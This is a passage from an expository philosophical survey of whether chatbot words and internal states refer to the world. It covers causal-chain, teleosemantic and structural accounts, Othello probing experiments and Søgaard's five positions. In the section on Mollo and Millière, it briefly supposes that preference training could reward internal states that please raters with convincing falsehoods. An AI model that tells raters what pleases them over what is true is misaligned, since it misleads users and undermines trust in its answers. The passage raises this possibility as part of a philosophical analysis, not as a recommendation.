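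Most sentences a chatbot prints are not copies, so the view needs an explanation of how new sentences can have meaning. Lederman and Mahowald first consider a program that draws one word at a time according to its frequency in a corpus. Each word is a copy, so "Shakespeare" refers derivatively. If the program happened to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence would have no derivative meaning, because nothing about meaningful sentences influenced the word order. A language model also copies single words, but it arranges them in ways that depend causally on the fact that its training text was intelligible. They think this is enough for a new sentence to inherit meaning.

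New names are harder to explain. A chatbot can draw a castle out of keyboard characters, invent a name for one of its towers and keep using it. No human author ever used the name for that tower, so the chatbot can't have inherited its reference from one. Lederman and Mahowald call this the novel reference problem. They propose that we may attribute beliefs and intentions to a model if doing so gives the most workable explanation of its behaviour, and that a model with intentions can coin a name as a person does. This is a large concession, since bibliotechnism began by denying that models have beliefs or intentions. Pepp more modestly suggests a primitive ability to have a particular object in mind, which a model might exercise on things it has read or produced. Either way, the explanation now depends on what is going on inside the model as well as on where its words came from.

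### What internal states are about

The name on a gravestone refers to the person buried there, although nothing inside the stone is about anyone. Similarly, the word "Paris" in a chatbot's output could refer to Paris even if none of the chatbot's internal states did, so the content of those states has to be explained separately.

According to Millière and Buckner, philosophers who want to explain the content of mental states in natural terms mostly agree on two conditions. The state has to carry reliable information about what it represents, and the system has to use that information. Researchers can test both conditions in language models. To find out whether a model represents a subject as singular or plural, they train a small classifier to read this off the model's internal vectors. When they erase that information from the vectors, the model starts to choose the wrong verb forms.

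A state must be capable of error to have content, and a state can meet both conditions without being capable of error. Suppose a state in a frog's brain makes the frog shoot out its tongue, and that flies usually cause the state but bees sometimes do. If the state is about whatever causes it, it is about flies or bees and is never wrong. To say that the frog mistook a bee for a fly, we need to know what the state is for. It is for catching flies, because the mechanism survived natural selection by helping frogs catch them.

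Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière apply this reasoning to language models in a 2025 paper that Millière and Buckner summarise. They argue that the models have a causal link to the world, since people saw Paris and wrote about it, and that our own link to Aristotle is no more direct. Whether the models' internal states have the function of carrying information about the world is harder to establish, because pretraining keeps whatever helps to predict the next word, which is a task within language. But when developers train a model on human preferences, they select internal states partly for their contribution to factually accurate answers. Those states then acquire that function, and they can fail at it. In an earlier version from 2023, Mollo and Millière also suggested that a prompt containing worked examples might set a standard of correctness, and that a model might learn such a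 standard from text alone in a narrow domain like a board game.

The best-studied case of this kind is a small transformer trained only on transcripts of moves in Othello, a board game played with black and white discs. Researchers found that they could read the position on the board from the network's internal vectors. When they changed the vectors so that one square appeared to hold the other colour, the network's next move was legal on the altered board. So training a network to predict text can produce internal states that track something other than text. Later work suggests that the network relied on many local rules, some of them conflicting, rather than on one consistent picture of the board. The list of moves also fully determines the position on the board, whereas sentences about Paris do not fully determine the city.

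Grindrod objects that post-training contributes too little to make the difference between states with content and states without. GPT-3 was already impressive before it was trained on human feedback, and that performance made us wonder about meaning. Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, similarly thinks that such training adjusts a model's output but leaves its representation of language largely unchanged. Both were writing in 2024, and reinforcement learning has since come to account for much more of what models can do. Also, if training keeps a state because it leads to accurate answers, producing those answers may be the state's function even if the state hardly changed.

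Mollo and Millière face a more serious worry, which is the frog's problem again. Raters can approve of a false answer that reads well, so training could have preserved an internal state because it helps to please them. A convincing falsehood would then not be a malfunction. Training on sums and proofs avoids this problem, but its standard of correctness concerns numbers rather than places like Paris.

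### What image input adds

Many chatbots now accept photographs as well as text, but this may not cure their lack of contact with the world, because a network receives a photograph as a list of numbers too. The photograph is connected to a door only because light from the door reached a camera, just as the word "door" is connected to doors because a person saw some and wrote about them. The photograph's connection is more direct and doesn't depend on convention. Its colours and edges vary with the door itself, while the spelling of "door" is arbitrary.

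Unlike text alone, captioned pictures give a model examples that tie colour words to colours, so swapping "red" and "green" would be noticeable. A model can also learn from them to pick out a door when someone asks for one, which the octopus could not do. Sahlgren and Carlsson call this visual understanding but do not call it referential. They imagine a robot doorman that sees a resident with a stack of boxes, hears "Door!" and opens the door, and they think it would be strange to insist that the robot had not understood.

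Some theories of meaning require contact of this kind. Schüle draws on Bertrand Russell, who held that we know a few things by direct acquaintance in perception and everything else by description. On that view, a text-only model cannot know what "this chair" refers to, and its sentences do not mirror any outside reality, at least not directly. A camera would give the model something closer to acquaintance.

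Perception matters much less to externalists. People who can't tell elms from beeches still refer to both, and a machine that sorts elm leaves from beech leaves by camera might have no words for either. Mollo and Millière's account implies that a model doesn't need images or a body to represent the world, and that having them isn't enough, because representation depends on the history of selection. A network trained only to predict the missing part of a photograph would have the same trouble representing the world as one trained only to predict the missing word.

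### Five positions

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, sorts the positions in this debate by their answers to three questions: whether a model grasps relations among expressions (which Søgaard calls inferential semantics), whether it has reference, and where that reference comes from. Five combinations of answers have defenders.

| Position | Inferential semantics | Reference | Source of reference | Defenders |
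|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form only | no | no | none | Bender and Koller |
| Inference only | yes | no | none | Piantadosi and Hill |
| Shared structure | yes | yes | similarity between the model's internal geometry and the world's | Pavlick |
| Causal chains | yes | yes | the history of the words | Mandelkern and Linzen, Koch |
| Chatbots only | yes | only after human feedback | interaction with people | Butlin, Mollo and Millière |

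Patrick Butlin defended the last position in 2021 but has since changed his mind. Søgaard prefers a sixth position, that both base models and chatbots have reference. He thinks they get it from both shared structure and causal chains. Colour words may get their reference mostly through structure, and proper names mostly through causal chains.

The dispute between the first two positions is largely about facts. If a model has a broad and interpretable network of relations among concepts, it can make inferences it has not memorised, and there is now plenty of evidence that models do. Søgaard suspects the remaining disagreement is over whether to call such inferences syntax or semantics.

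The distances among a language model's word vectors may resemble the distances among an image model's vectors for pictures, even though the vector for "dog" does not itself resemble a dog. Researchers have found the resemblance close enough to match words with images by a simple linear map, much as they align word vectors from different languages. Søgaard counts this as weak reference, meaning reference to another representation of the world rather than to the world itself. But the researchers supply the image model and the map, and a text-only model contains only the word vectors. The result therefore shows that its vectors hold enough information to be matched with things, but leaves open whether the model itself refers to them. We need a theory of meaning to decide whether matching structure could ever amount to reference.

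Evidence from language models can do little to settle whether reference depends on shared structure or causal chains. Søgaard proposes looking for a model that refers without any internal model of the world, but nobody could recognise one without first deciding whether a causal history is enough for reference. Søgaard also objects that causal theories are too permissive, since they would count a network that had learned only that capital letters follow full stops as understanding language. That is a fair objection to a causal theory of understanding, but Mandelkern and Linzen offer a theory of what words refer to, and Luke can refer to Peano while understanding very little about him.

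Søgaard argues against the view that only chatbots refer by imagining a base model already so good at dialogue that fine-tuning changes none of its weights. The chatbot and the base model are then identical, yet on this view only the chatbot refers. Copies of both could circulate online with nothing to tell them apart. Søgaard finds this absurd. An externalist need not, because a perfect forgery of a banknote is still a forgery, and speakers on Putnam's two planets have the same beliefs but refer to different things by "water". Only history distinguishes the two models, so how one reacts to the thought experiment depends on how far one thinks history can determine reference.

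### Causal theories and distributional models

"Distributional" describes where a model gets its information, and on a causal theory reference depends on something else. Lederman and Mahowald's frequency program and a modern base model both learn only from the distribution of text. In their account, both produce words that refer, but only the base model produces meaningful sentences. A station announcement system with hand-written templates uses no statistics of text, and its "Oslo" refers to Oslo because the people who wrote the templates used the name that way. The ants' trail is not distributional either, and it does not refer to anything.

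The label "model of distributional semantics" matters more on Mollo and Millière's account, where pretraining on text alone does not give a network's states the function of tracking the world. But reference still depends on which states later training selected, and these could differ between two chatbots built from the same base model.

This affects the old complaint that distributional models do not capture reference. Lenci imagines a reader who knows aardvarks only from books and could not pick one out at the zoo. If Kripke and Putnam are right, she still refers to aardvarks every time she writes the word. Her inability to recognise them is a real limit on what she learned from text, and the same limit applies to a model trained on the same books.
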